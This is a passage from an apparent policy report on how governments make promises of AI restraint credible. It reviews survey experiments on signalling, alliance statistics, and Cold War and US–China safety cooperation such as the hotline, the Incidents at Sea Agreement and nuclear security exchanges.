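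| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers some or all of the cost if it keeps its word | Investment in more interpretable models; work on AI standards |

A single action often combines several types of cost. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek puts the upkeep of one NATO nuclear base at about $260 million a year. An observer who counted only the construction would miss much of the signal.

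Reducible costs, which the sender partly recovers by following through, are the least intuitive. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from Guantanamo, and Soviet military intelligence reported an order for US hospitals to prepare for casualties. These steps would have reduced the harm to the United States in a war, though not helped it win, so its threat to fight became easier to believe. The same logic applies to a promise of restraint. A developer that pays early for interpretable models, whose internal workings people can examine, recovers some of that money if it later submits to inspection, because inspection will then be cheaper. If it never submits, much of the money is wasted.

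CSET's examples fit the categories only roughly. CSET lists licensing rules under sunk costs, but companies have to comply with them every year. A government can also stop paying for chip accounting at any time. Quek recognised this weakness in some installment costs and suggested that a sender may also have to tie its hands before others will believe it will keep paying.

The brief also warns that signals can harm the sender in unintended ways. American statements about "democratic AI" signal a commitment to civil liberties and privacy, but they risk a rift with partners that do not share those principles and invite charges of hypocrisy. If a safety group uses language that reassures its democratic members, others may conclude that entry depends on political alignment. Companies complicate signaling because they may weigh the trade-offs differently from their home governments. According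 to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, a signal can be powerful when public and private messages and actions are coupled.

### Which threats people believe

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each person read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The text also gave the threat's cost to X, randomly set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly). Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

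| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Compared with a costless threat, a high cost raised the rating by 0.85 points when it was sunk, 0.46 when it tied X's hands and 1.84 when X could recover it. These three increases are statistically significant, but the 0.35-point increase for installment costs is not (p = 0.147), possibly because people discount future costs.

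Low costs helped only when X could recover them. For the other three types, a threat that cost 2 scored slightly below one that cost nothing, although chance could explain those gaps. Quek takes this as support for Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. If people judge safety measures the same way, a token gesture such as a small research fund may earn no trust.

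The averages make the ranking of the four types look more certain than it is. The reported p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.89 points for tied hands and −0.12 to 0.82 for installment costs, so either effect could be close to zero or about as large as the estimate for sunk costs. Wording also affected the ratings, which ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the costless threats. In the reducible-cost scenario, X recovered everything it had paid if it carried out the threat, which a real government could rarely expect.

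Earlier games that Quek ran in 2016 with real incentives give more reason for caution. Senders behaved as the theory predicts and were more likely to sink costs when the experiment had given them high resolve. But receivers were equally likely to give way with or without the signal. Costless threats deterred 51% of their recipients in the online version and 56% in a laboratory version at MIT. The costly signal cost only 2 on the ten-point scale, so the result agrees with the later finding that small sunk costs add nothing.

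### Why a promise of restraint is harder to believe

These experiments tested threats, while safety cooperation depends mostly on assurances. A government that intends to carry out a threat loses nothing by binding itself to do so, but restraint requires even an honest government to give something up.

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) presented a nationally representative sample of Americans with a hypothetical dispute in which China makes a demand of the United States. Respondents judged whether China would keep contesting the US military presence even if Washington accepted the demand. Making China more powerful in the scenario reduced the credibility of its assurance by 0.18 to 0.28 points, depending on the statistical specification, while giving it a reputation for restraint increased credibility by 0.29 to 0.35 points.

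*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that power makes a state's threats more believable because the state can carry them out, but for the same reason the target wonders what would stop it from demanding more. Similarly, as a coalition that pools talent and computing power grows stronger, outsiders have more reason to doubt its promises, unless its members have a record of holding back when they could have pressed an advantage.

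AI may make the problem worse. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a theoretical paper, examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two obstacles. The first is the power shift problem. Suppose breaking a promise would do the United States 10 units of harm through lost reputation and bring it 4 units of benefit. The promise is credible today, but if a breakthrough in AI raised the benefit to 40, the same loss of reputation would no longer deter the United States from breaking it. A hostile government could therefore behave well until it had the breakthrough. The second is the type shift problem. Signalling models usually assume that a government's character stays fixed, but officials are replaced, and people may change their aims once overwhelming power is within reach.

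Patell and Guest also doubt that audience costs would help much. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. A bad reputation abroad hurts because other states can retaliate in later dealings, but they may lose that ability if one state becomes dominant.

An adversary is easier to reassure if it doubts that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that the United States would use one aggressively. It then needs only enough reassurance to keep it from taking extreme action. Patell and Guest had preventive war in mind, but the argument also applies to a rival deciding whether to speed up its developers.

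A rival may also not distinguish between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. By the same reasoning, they might treat a company's decision to withhold a model as an act of the US government and blame the government if the company reversed it.

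### When a signal provokes

A clear, costly signal can still make matters worse. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2021) used survey experiments in *Coercion and Provocation* to study whether harm or threats can strengthen an opponent's resolve instead of weakening it. This is hard to test because people who read that a rival has attacked may also change their view of its strength or aims, and want a tougher response for that reason alone.

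The researchers built a hypothetical natural experiment into the scenario. Something close to chance decided whether the harmful act took place, so respondents had little reason to draw wider conclusions about the attacker. The researchers also used a placebo treatment and checked for other explanations, including the common reasoning that losses already suffered must not be in vain. They found strong evidence that provocation exists, but only suggestive evidence that it is caused by honour, vengeance and concern for reputation. Peace Science Digest's *Threatened or Actual Harm Can Provoke an Adversary Rather Than Coerce Them* stresses that an act is more likely to provoke when the target country sees it as a challenge to its honour.

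The finding does not transfer directly to joint tests of AI models, because such tests injure nobody. Honour may still be involved when a group publicly turns a great power away, but much less so when the group has not invited it yet.

In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) draw on two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment in China to argue that leaders who invoke a foreign provocation face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough. A Chinese government that denounced a safety group as an attempt at containment might therefore find it harder to join the group later. Founders who want China to be able to join have a reason to avoid giving Beijing an occasion to denounce the group.

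### Seeing the matter from the other side

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, a survey experiment in China and the United States, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) found that considering the other country's point of view changed which policies people preferred, but often in the direction of escalation. The experiment tested an idea common among diplomats, that empathy can resolve the security dilemma because both sides might relax if each understood that the other was frightened. Members of both publics responded in ways consistent with the security dilemma, and Chinese respondents did so more strongly.

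One explanation is that the result depends on what people already believe about the other side. Those who expect a frightened rival will imagine fear and recommend reassurance, while those who expect an ambitious rival will imagine ambition and may become more certain that only firmness will work.

Reminding people of the facts does not seem to help much either. *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* tested ways to reduce perceptions of threat between the United States and China. The researchers asked respondents to consider four things that scholars expect to calm such fears: the difference between offensive and defensive forces, economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. However, a reminder is weaker than a real change in circumstances. For example, a Chinese evaluator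 who took part in a test would learn more about its purpose than a newspaper reader who was told it was defensive.

Specialists may make the same errors as the public. Abbe (2026), a monograph on how American observers understand China, finds that these observers tend to project their own outlook onto Chinese decision makers, while Chinese observers tend to see the relationship as adversarial and unequal. Abbe still considers perspective-taking necessary and recommends training people with the cognitive flexibility that competition requires.

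*The Damocles Delusion* presents evidence that a sense of power inflates the perception of threat, although one would expect weak states to be the most fearful. In an experiment in the United States, people perceived more threat when power was rising than when it was declining. Cold War documents from the US government show a similar pattern, in which a sense of American power went with greater perceived threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. If this holds for AI, a coalition that pulls ahead of a rival may become more suspicious of it.

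### Leaders, advisers and the public

Few of the participants in these studies were leaders, but this matters less than one might expect. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had given to both political elites and ordinary citizens. He concluded that political scientists overstate the gap in how the two groups make decisions. Many of the differences in their attitudes come from the elites' demographics rather than any special expertise.

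The most useful evidence on signalling comes from *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018), which reports similar experiments on decision makers from the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, and on the public. Both groups saw a state as more resolved when it tied its hands or sank costs. But leaders differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and this depended more on their general outlook on foreign policy than on their military or political experience. A safety commitment may therefore persuade one faction in Beijing or Washington but not another.

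Leaders also rarely judge a signal on their own. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment in which groups began with a higher estimate of the adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when new information arrived. If committees judge hostility in the same way, how a safety group is founded may matter more than what it does afterwards. An invitation sent to the rival two years later would have to overcome a first impression that an invitation at the start would have shaped.

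Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combined a time-pressure experiment with surveys, an analysis of Cold War texts and a case study of Ronald Reagan to examine what they call the intuitive nature of deterrence. They found that quick, intuitive judgement favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought favours diplomacy. Advance notice of a joint test could therefore help by giving officials time to think before they respond.

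Real signals also compete with a lot of other news. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) repeated several well-known survey experiments, varying the amount of background in the scenario, and found that added context weakened the effects. Quek removed nearly all context to isolate each mechanism, so his figures probably overstate how much a single signal would influence an official who reads intelligence reports daily.

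Officials may misjudge their own public as well. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public, taken between 2004 and 2024. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. In a separate experiment, they underestimated how much the public responds to cues from international organisations. The surveys did not ask about AI, but officials who rule out an AI agreement because they expect voters to reject it may be making the same mistake.

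### What alliance statistics can tell

Statistics on alliances cover a much longer period than experiments do, and they measure states' actions rather than opinions. The usual starting point is Ashley Leeds's *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003). She examined whether, in each year from 1816 to 1944, one state in a pair started a militarised dispute with the other, meaning a threat, display or use of force. She also recorded what each alliance treaty obliged its members to do. A potential target was less likely to face a dispute if an ally had promised to defend it. A potential attacker was more likely to start one if another state had promised to join its attack or to stay neutral.

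In *Do Alliances Really Deter?* (2015), Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers argued that deterrence should be tested by what happens when a state gains an ally, so they compared the periods before and after an alliance formed. They did not find the deterrent effect that Leeds had reported, and their results for the years before nuclear weapons suggested that new alliances might even have made conflict more likely. Leeds and Jesse Johnson replied in 2017 that this comparison was a poor test of the theory and that the evidence still favoured deterrence.

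The dispute has lasted because states look for allies when they already expect trouble, which can make a useful pact seem harmful. Suppose 200 of 1,000 states face a dangerous neighbour. Without a pact, their yearly chance of being attacked is 20%, compared with 2% for the other 800. A pact halves the risk for any state that signs one. Half of the endangered states sign, as do 40 of the others.

| | States | Expected attacks | Rate |
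|---|---|---|---|
| With a pact | 140 | 10.4 | 7.4% |
| Without a pact | 860 | 35.2 | 4.1% |

The states with pacts come under attack almost twice as often as those without, even though each pact halves the risk. Comparing the same state before and after it signs can also mislead if the danger was growing anyway. If a state's risk of attack was 5% last year and would have been 20% this year, a pact that halves it still leaves the risk at 10%, twice last year's level.

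Selection can also make alliances look better at preventing war than they are. Governments avoid promising to defend a country that is likely to drag them into a war, so the countries that obtain pacts may be those that were safest to begin with. Researchers can adjust for rivalry, distance and military strength, but they have no dataset of what foreign ministries privately expected in, say, 1890. A study of AI groups would face the same difficulty. If governments form a group because a rival is already racing, the rival's later acceleration would not show that the group caused it.

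*Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) used alliance statistics to compare two types of costly signal. Formal alliances with nuclear-armed states tie hands, while stationing nuclear weapons on an ally's soil sinks costs. The alliances were associated with fewer attacks, but stationing the weapons added no further protection. Quek's survey gives no reason to expect that ranking, so it would be unwise to assume that one type of signal works best everywhere.

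Very little of this carries over to a testing network. A defence pact deters because an attacker expects to fight more than one country. A testing network makes no promise to fight, so it has no comparable means of deterring anyone, and its rival has less to fear from it. Leeds's attention to the content of the promise does seem to carry over. In her data, alliances with different obligations had opposite effects. The stag hunt example made a similar distinction between members that limit their own development and members that only help one another.

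### An experiment on exclusive safety groups

None of the experiments described above presents people with an AI safety group that includes or excludes a rival, or compares support for AI restraint between the two cases. The studies of provocation and perspective-taking make it plausible that exclusion could alarm a rival's public, but they don't show how strong the reaction would be or whether forming the group differently would prevent it.

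Researchers could adapt Quek's design to find out. Chinese respondents would read that the United States and several partners had begun to test advanced models together. Researchers would randomly assign each respondent to read that the group had invited China, had refused to admit it, or had published its methods without inviting it. Respondents would then rate how hostile the group seemed and whether China should develop AI faster. Americans would read the same story about a group led by China. Another version could add that the members had agreed to limit their own models, which would separate the effect of exclusion from the effect of the group's promises.

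Such a study would need to be larger than Quek's. The spread of his ratings implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points, researchers would need about 630 people for each version of the text, compared with roughly 140 in each of his groups. Online panels can supply that many members of the public, but recruiting that many officials would be far harder, especially in China, so a test on decision makers could probably detect only large effects.

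## Cases in which rivals cooperated on safety

Historical cases show how governments behave in real crises, which experiments cannot reproduce. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on several safety matters while keeping their missiles aimed at each other. The United States later tried similar cooperation with China. In each of the five cases below, the rivals gave each other some things and withheld others, and most of the arrangements were later tested by a crisis.

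### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a message between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take half a day to encode, send and translate. The following June, the American and Soviet governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), which created the hotline, a teleprinter circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as backup. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

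The Moscow–Washington hotline required very little trust. Each side gave the other four sets of teleprinter equipment, so that Moscow could write in Russian and Washington in English. The Soviet Union bought its encoding machines from the United States. Each sender prepared the keying tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other capital. The machines were a commercial model, so neither government had to reveal the ciphers that protected its other secrets. They divided the cable rental by distance, with the Soviet Union paying for the stretch from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paying for Washington to London, and the two splitting the rest.

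In their 1964 platform, Republicans complained that Kennedy had opened a hotline to an enemy before opening one to an ally. Compliance was easy to check, because operators exchanged test messages around the clock and would soon notice a dead line. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the United States used the hotline to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. The two governments used it again in the 1973 war, though it did not prevent a confrontation. On 24 October Brezhnev threatened to send troops to Egypt, and the United States put its forces on worldwide alert. Both governments still thought the line worth improving, and the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) records one of three upgrades.

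### Kennedy's steps and the Soviet replies

The hotline was one of several conciliatory steps that summer. They resembled a scheme called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT, which the psychologist Charles Osgood had published a year earlier in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. One side announces a small concession as part of a wider plan, carries it out on schedule and invites the rival to respond in kind, without demanding a promise first. The next concession can be larger if the rival responds; otherwise, the initiator tries a few more small ones. The initiator keeps its ability to retaliate throughout, so no single step leaves it exposed.

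On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming most Voice of America broadcasts. At the United Nations, the Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending observers to Yemen, and the United States dropped its objection to full status for the Hungarian delegation. In August the two governments and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

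The United States and the Soviet Union kept their nuclear weapons and went on testing underground after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff made a vigorous underground programme a condition of their support for the treaty. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, although the physicist Edward Teller testified against it. Each side could check most of the other's steps without entering its territory. Anyone with a radio could tell whether the Soviet Union had stopped jamming Western broadcasts, and aircraft could pick up fallout from an atmospheric test. The treaty left out underground tests largely because the governments could not agree on inspections.

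The thaw ran into trouble in October, when Soviet troops held up an American convoy on the road to Berlin for about two days and Soviet police then arrested a visiting Yale professor, Frederick Barghoorn, as a spy. They released him after Kennedy protested, and the test ban survived both incidents. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called the whole episode "the Kennedy experiment" and took it as support for Osgood's theory. It is weaker evidence than an actual experiment would be, because Khrushchev had agreed to receive Western negotiators in Moscow before Kennedy gave the speech, and his quarrel with China gave him separate reasons to want a treaty.

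### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other so closely that some collided. The destroyer USS Walker scraped against Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days in May 1967. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. U.S. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1972. The summit's missile treaties overshadowed it, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

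In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the US and Soviet navies committed to rules of conduct and to sharing information, without giving up any ships. Crews would not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships or shine searchlights on them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement also called for three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, reports on incidents through naval attachés, and a yearly review meeting. A 1973 protocol banned simulated attacks on nonmilitary ships.

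In talks on the U.S.–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement, Soviet negotiators wanted ships and aircraft to keep a fixed distance from one another, but the Americans refused. The United States also insisted on excluding encounters between submarines, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Both navies therefore remained free to do the kind of surveillance they valued most.

Crews could watch and photograph one another, which gave officers evidence to discuss at the yearly meeting. The first serious test was the war of October 1973, when the Soviet squadron in the Mediterranean grew to more than 90 ships and practised attacks on American carrier groups, but the fleets avoided a clash. The agreement did not cover territorial waters, and in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Soviet-claimed waters in the Black Sea.

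The yearly meetings continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russian and American officers met in Moscow in 2016 and in Newport, Rhode Island, in 2017 (EU Reporter, 2017), and again in Moscow in 2018 (U.S. Navy, 2018). By then Russia had annexed Crimea, and the officers were discussing Russian fighters that had intercepted American aircraft. A speech on the website of the Naval History and Heritage Command attributes the agreement to a "cold-eyed assessment" that an accident between heavily armed ships could start a world war.

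### Helping a rival to secure its nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. In 1962 Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons stationed in Europe. The United States had reason to want them on Soviet weapons too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill Americans. But explaining how a weapon is locked may reveal how the weapon works or how to defeat the lock.

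In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asked why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some rivals but not others. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the main factors in his answer are the complexity of the technology and mutual trust. A rival can copy a simple device from a general description, but a complex one depends on know-how that engineers pass on by working together. Working together exposes more of each side's secrets, so governments allow it only where there is a good deal of trust.

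#### The Soviet Union and Russia

The early permissive action links (PALs) were combination locks added to existing nuclear weapons, and the idea was easy to convey. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon lawyer, described them in a public speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, partly for Soviet listeners, but did not reveal the circuitry or the codes. American officials could not check whether the Soviet Union adopted the idea, and it is still unclear how much the speech influenced Soviet designs.

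After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States went much further. It feared that Russia would lose control of warheads and nuclear material, so from the early 1990s it supplied containers and armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit, upgraded railcars, and provided detectors and accounting systems for plutonium and uranium. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories visited one another's sites. A 1994 agreement allowed them to exchange unclassified information on warhead safety and security, but both governments kept their warhead designs secret.

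Critics in Congress objected that American money freed Russian funds for new weapons, and Russian security officials suspected the visitors of spying. American auditors checked how Russia used the equipment, and laboratory staff could see some of it in use. In 1999, at the height of Russian anger over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, the two governments extended the agreement behind the programme. But at the end of 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, Russia ended most joint work on securing its nuclear material.

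#### China

In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes an early request for help from Chinese scientists. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory who was by then a private citizen, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur and brought home a request for permissive action link (PAL) technology, which prevents unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Energy Department officials refused, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their legal argument looks weak, because the treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to make them, and it counts China among the states that have them. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. By 1994, Los Alamos suspected that Russia might have supplied the technology instead.

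Civilian cooperation went better. From 1984, American laboratories trained Chinese specialists to measure and account for nuclear material, and those specialists laid the foundation of China's safeguards system. In 1994 the State Department also approved exchanges with China's weapons laboratories, but limited them to nonproliferation and safeguards, and six American agencies oversaw every contact. Most officials in Washington worried about espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. As a result, Hecker writes, Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

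Friendly scientists still kept secrets from one another. In October 1994, Hu Side, head of the Chinese weapons laboratory, was hosting Hecker's delegation in Mianyang when Hu's organisation carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur. Hecker learned of the timing only later. A recent history by Hui Zhang describes the test as a step towards more advanced warheads. The Americans had also been curious about China's work, and three of the five members of a Los Alamos group that visited Lop Nur in 1990 worked on foreign intelligence.

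The exchange collapsed in 1999. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen the designs of America's most advanced warheads, and *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos. The Chinese government cut off contact with the laboratories. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed that China had obtained classified information by espionage, but thought China had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. The panel also advised keeping scientific contacts, but Congress ignored the advice.

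An attempt to restart the work failed over the wording of a letter. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a senior American official to state in writing that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear security agency, could get agreement in Washington on "legal" but not on "beneficial". The wording was personal for Qian because the Cox report had led many Chinese people to believe that their weapons scientists owed their success to theft.

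Cooperation resumed with the civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve the protection of 11 facilities holding radioactive material. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a technical programme that Stanford ran with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020. *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress) argues that the two countries have worked together productively despite their other quarrels. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing.

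#### How far complexity and trust explain the difference

Ding's explanation fits much of this history. A speech was enough to share the idea of a lock. Work on warhead safety needed close contact, which the United States allowed with Russia but not with China. Cooperation with China on less sensitive safeguards recovered after the Cox report.

Hecker's account suggests that cooperation also depends on who trusts whom. The scientists got on well enough for Agnew to walk through the tunnels at Lop Nur, but the agencies in Washington and later Congress did not share their confidence. China had conducted about 45 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union, so American critics could reasonably fear that China would learn more from an exchange than the United States would. Hecker had a stake in the programme and in the reputation of his laboratory, so his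 judgement that Washington was too suspicious deserves some caution.

Safety also cannot always be separated from military strength. In Zhang's account, China's last series of tests helped it make warheads that were safer but also smaller and lighter. An American scientist who helped make the warheads safer might also have helped make them smaller and lighter.

### Reactor operators after Chernobyl

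The companies and ministries that ran nuclear power stations had a different reason to cooperate. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster showed them that an accident at one plant could turn the public against every operator. In May 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo and a coordinating office in London.

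Members of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) exchange reports of accidents and near misses and visit one another's plants. From the early 1990s, engineers from other operators also carried out peer reviews, watching staff at work and giving managers a list of weaknesses. Members did not have to share reactor designs or commercial secrets. WANO keeps its reviews from the public, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether a member has acted on one. Critics object that this secrecy protects poor operators, while its defenders reply that managers would otherwise hide their mistakes.

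WANO's reviews did not prevent the Fukushima disaster in 2011, although the plant's operator was a member. WANO then decided to review every plant at least once every four years and to look more closely at emergency preparations. When Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant in March 2022, WANO, as an association of operators, had no authority over them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, negotiated access and stationed experts there.

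### What the cases have in common, and failures with the same features

All five cases dealt with narrow subjects, and technical or military staff did much of the work. In most, each side gave something roughly comparable, and nobody had to pretend that the rivalry was over. Some failed efforts also had these features, so they don't guarantee success.

The narrow scope of the American programme with China's weapons laboratories was part of the problem. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of the laboratory's 20,000 employees worked on securing nuclear material and related tasks. The rest looked after China's warheads and wanted to work on basic science, which Washington had ruled out. Cooperation needs a subject that is small enough to be safe but still matters to the people on both sides who do the work.

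Technical staff can recognise a shared danger more easily than politicians, but they cannot protect an agreement from politics. The scientists in the China exchange were capable, but their access to secrets made them easy targets for accusations of spying. When Hu discussed a revival in 2004, he expected government officials to play a key role. The naval agreement had political protection from the start because serving officers ran it under their governments' authority.

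A rival may never reciprocate. In April 1978 President Carter postponed production of the neutron bomb, a warhead designed to kill mainly by radiation, and said his final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint. The Soviet Union kept deploying its new SS-20 missiles. In the China exchange, both sides could see the imbalance. After the Americans had toured Lop Nur, Chinese visitors asked in 1994 to see the Nevada test site, and the Energy Department refused.

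A later quarrel does less harm to cooperation if the rivals have not claimed to be friends. At the summit that produced the naval agreement, Nixon and Brezhnev also signed a broad statement of principles, promising restraint and renouncing efforts to gain advantage at the other's expense. Those promises soon led to accusations, but the navies kept meeting. Limited aims do not guarantee success, however, as the record of the telephone and consultation arrangements between the American and Chinese militaries shows.

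These arrangements are narrow, run by professionals and formally reciprocal, but they have repeatedly failed when the United States needed them. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would take his call. In August 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks, including meetings on safety at sea that dated from a 1998 agreement, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

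The Soviet Union treated the hotline and the naval meetings as useful in a crisis, whereas China has often cut off contact in protest. Chinese officials also argue that the United States could avoid dangerous encounters by ending its surveillance near China's coast. To them, a safety rule may look like permission for the surveillance to continue. The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 will therefore be of little use unless both governments want to answer it in a crisis.

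The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a non-profit organisation, reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security, but Chinese and American experts still met in July 2026 at the joint training centre near Beijing. Thorpe, also of NTI, regards these unofficial meetings as a way to manage risks while official channels are down. The meetings can help experts stay in touch and exchange ideas, but the experts cannot commit their governments to anything.

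### The limits of the method and of the nuclear analogy

Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and in most of them cooperation got far enough to leave a record. Proposals that officials rejected at the first meeting are harder to find, and a feature common among successes may be just as common among failures. If technical staff ran 90% of successful arrangements and 80% of failed ones, their presence in a new arrangement would be only weak evidence that it would succeed. The crises also differed in severity, so an arrangement that survived one might not survive another.

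We cannot observe what would have happened if the same governments had behaved differently. The hotline may have helped in 1967, or the two leaders, who both wanted to avoid a war, might have found another way to communicate without it. Cooperation also tends to begin when governments already see a common danger, so some of its apparent success may be due to that shared fear.

Scholars disagree about whether any lessons from nuclear weapons apply to AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons and identified several recurring criticisms. A nuclear weapon is a specific military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start, but private companies lead the development of AI. AI also changes faster than institutions can respond. Governments disagree about the dangers of AI, whereas Hiroshima left little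 doubt about the dangers of nuclear weapons.

Verification may be the most serious difficulty. Governments owned all the weapons in the Cold War cases, and satellites could count missile silos. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy without any visible sign. Some of the researchers Hatz reviewed therefore propose monitoring the advanced chips that developers need, much as inspectors monitor uranium. One of them, Mauricio Baker, argues that this could make verification manageable if governments prepare the methods in time. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controls on them do little once a developer has released a model.

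Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show what will not work. She cites the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the groups she reviewed, concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it appeared to preserve American dominance. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which in their account became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. An AI agreement that froze the lead of one country or coalition would give a rival the same reason to refuse.

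The criticisms do not apply equally to all five cases. The difference between warheads and software matters a great deal for any agreement that depends on counting, but less for a hotline, which depends on whether officials want to talk. The operators' association is the closest precedent for cooperation among AI companies, since its members run the technology themselves and learn from one another's accidents. But power stations in different countries seldom compete for the same customers, so their operators have less to lose by admitting a mistake than AI developers do.

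## Cases of hedging and of clubs that left a rival outside

The hotline and the naval agreement involved only the two rivals. Other states also affect a rivalry through how closely they work with each side and whom they admit to their groups. Southeast Asian governments have spent three decades trying not to choose between the United States and China. Neutral governments helped the two Cold War alliances agree on terms in 1975. Members of an export-control club and of an environmental treaty had to decide how to treat important non-members.

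### What scholars mean by hedging

International relations scholars used to expect a weaker state to either balance against a rising great power or bandwagon with it. A state balances by arming itself and finding allies against the power, and bandwagons by accepting a subordinate role in return for protection or profit. Most Southeast Asian governments did neither as China grew stronger after the Cold War, and scholars called their approach "hedging", a term from finance. An investor hedges by holding an asset that should gain value if the main investment loses value.

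Evelyn Goh's *Meeting the China Challenge* (2005), a study for the East-West Center, described hedging as a set of strategies for states that cannot settle on balancing, bandwagoning or neutrality. These states cultivate a middle position to avoid choosing one side at the obvious expense of the other. Southeast Asian governments encouraged the United States to act as a counterweight to China, engaged China in the hope that its leaders would adopt international rules, and gave other major powers a stake in the region. They feared both American withdrawal and Chinese domination.

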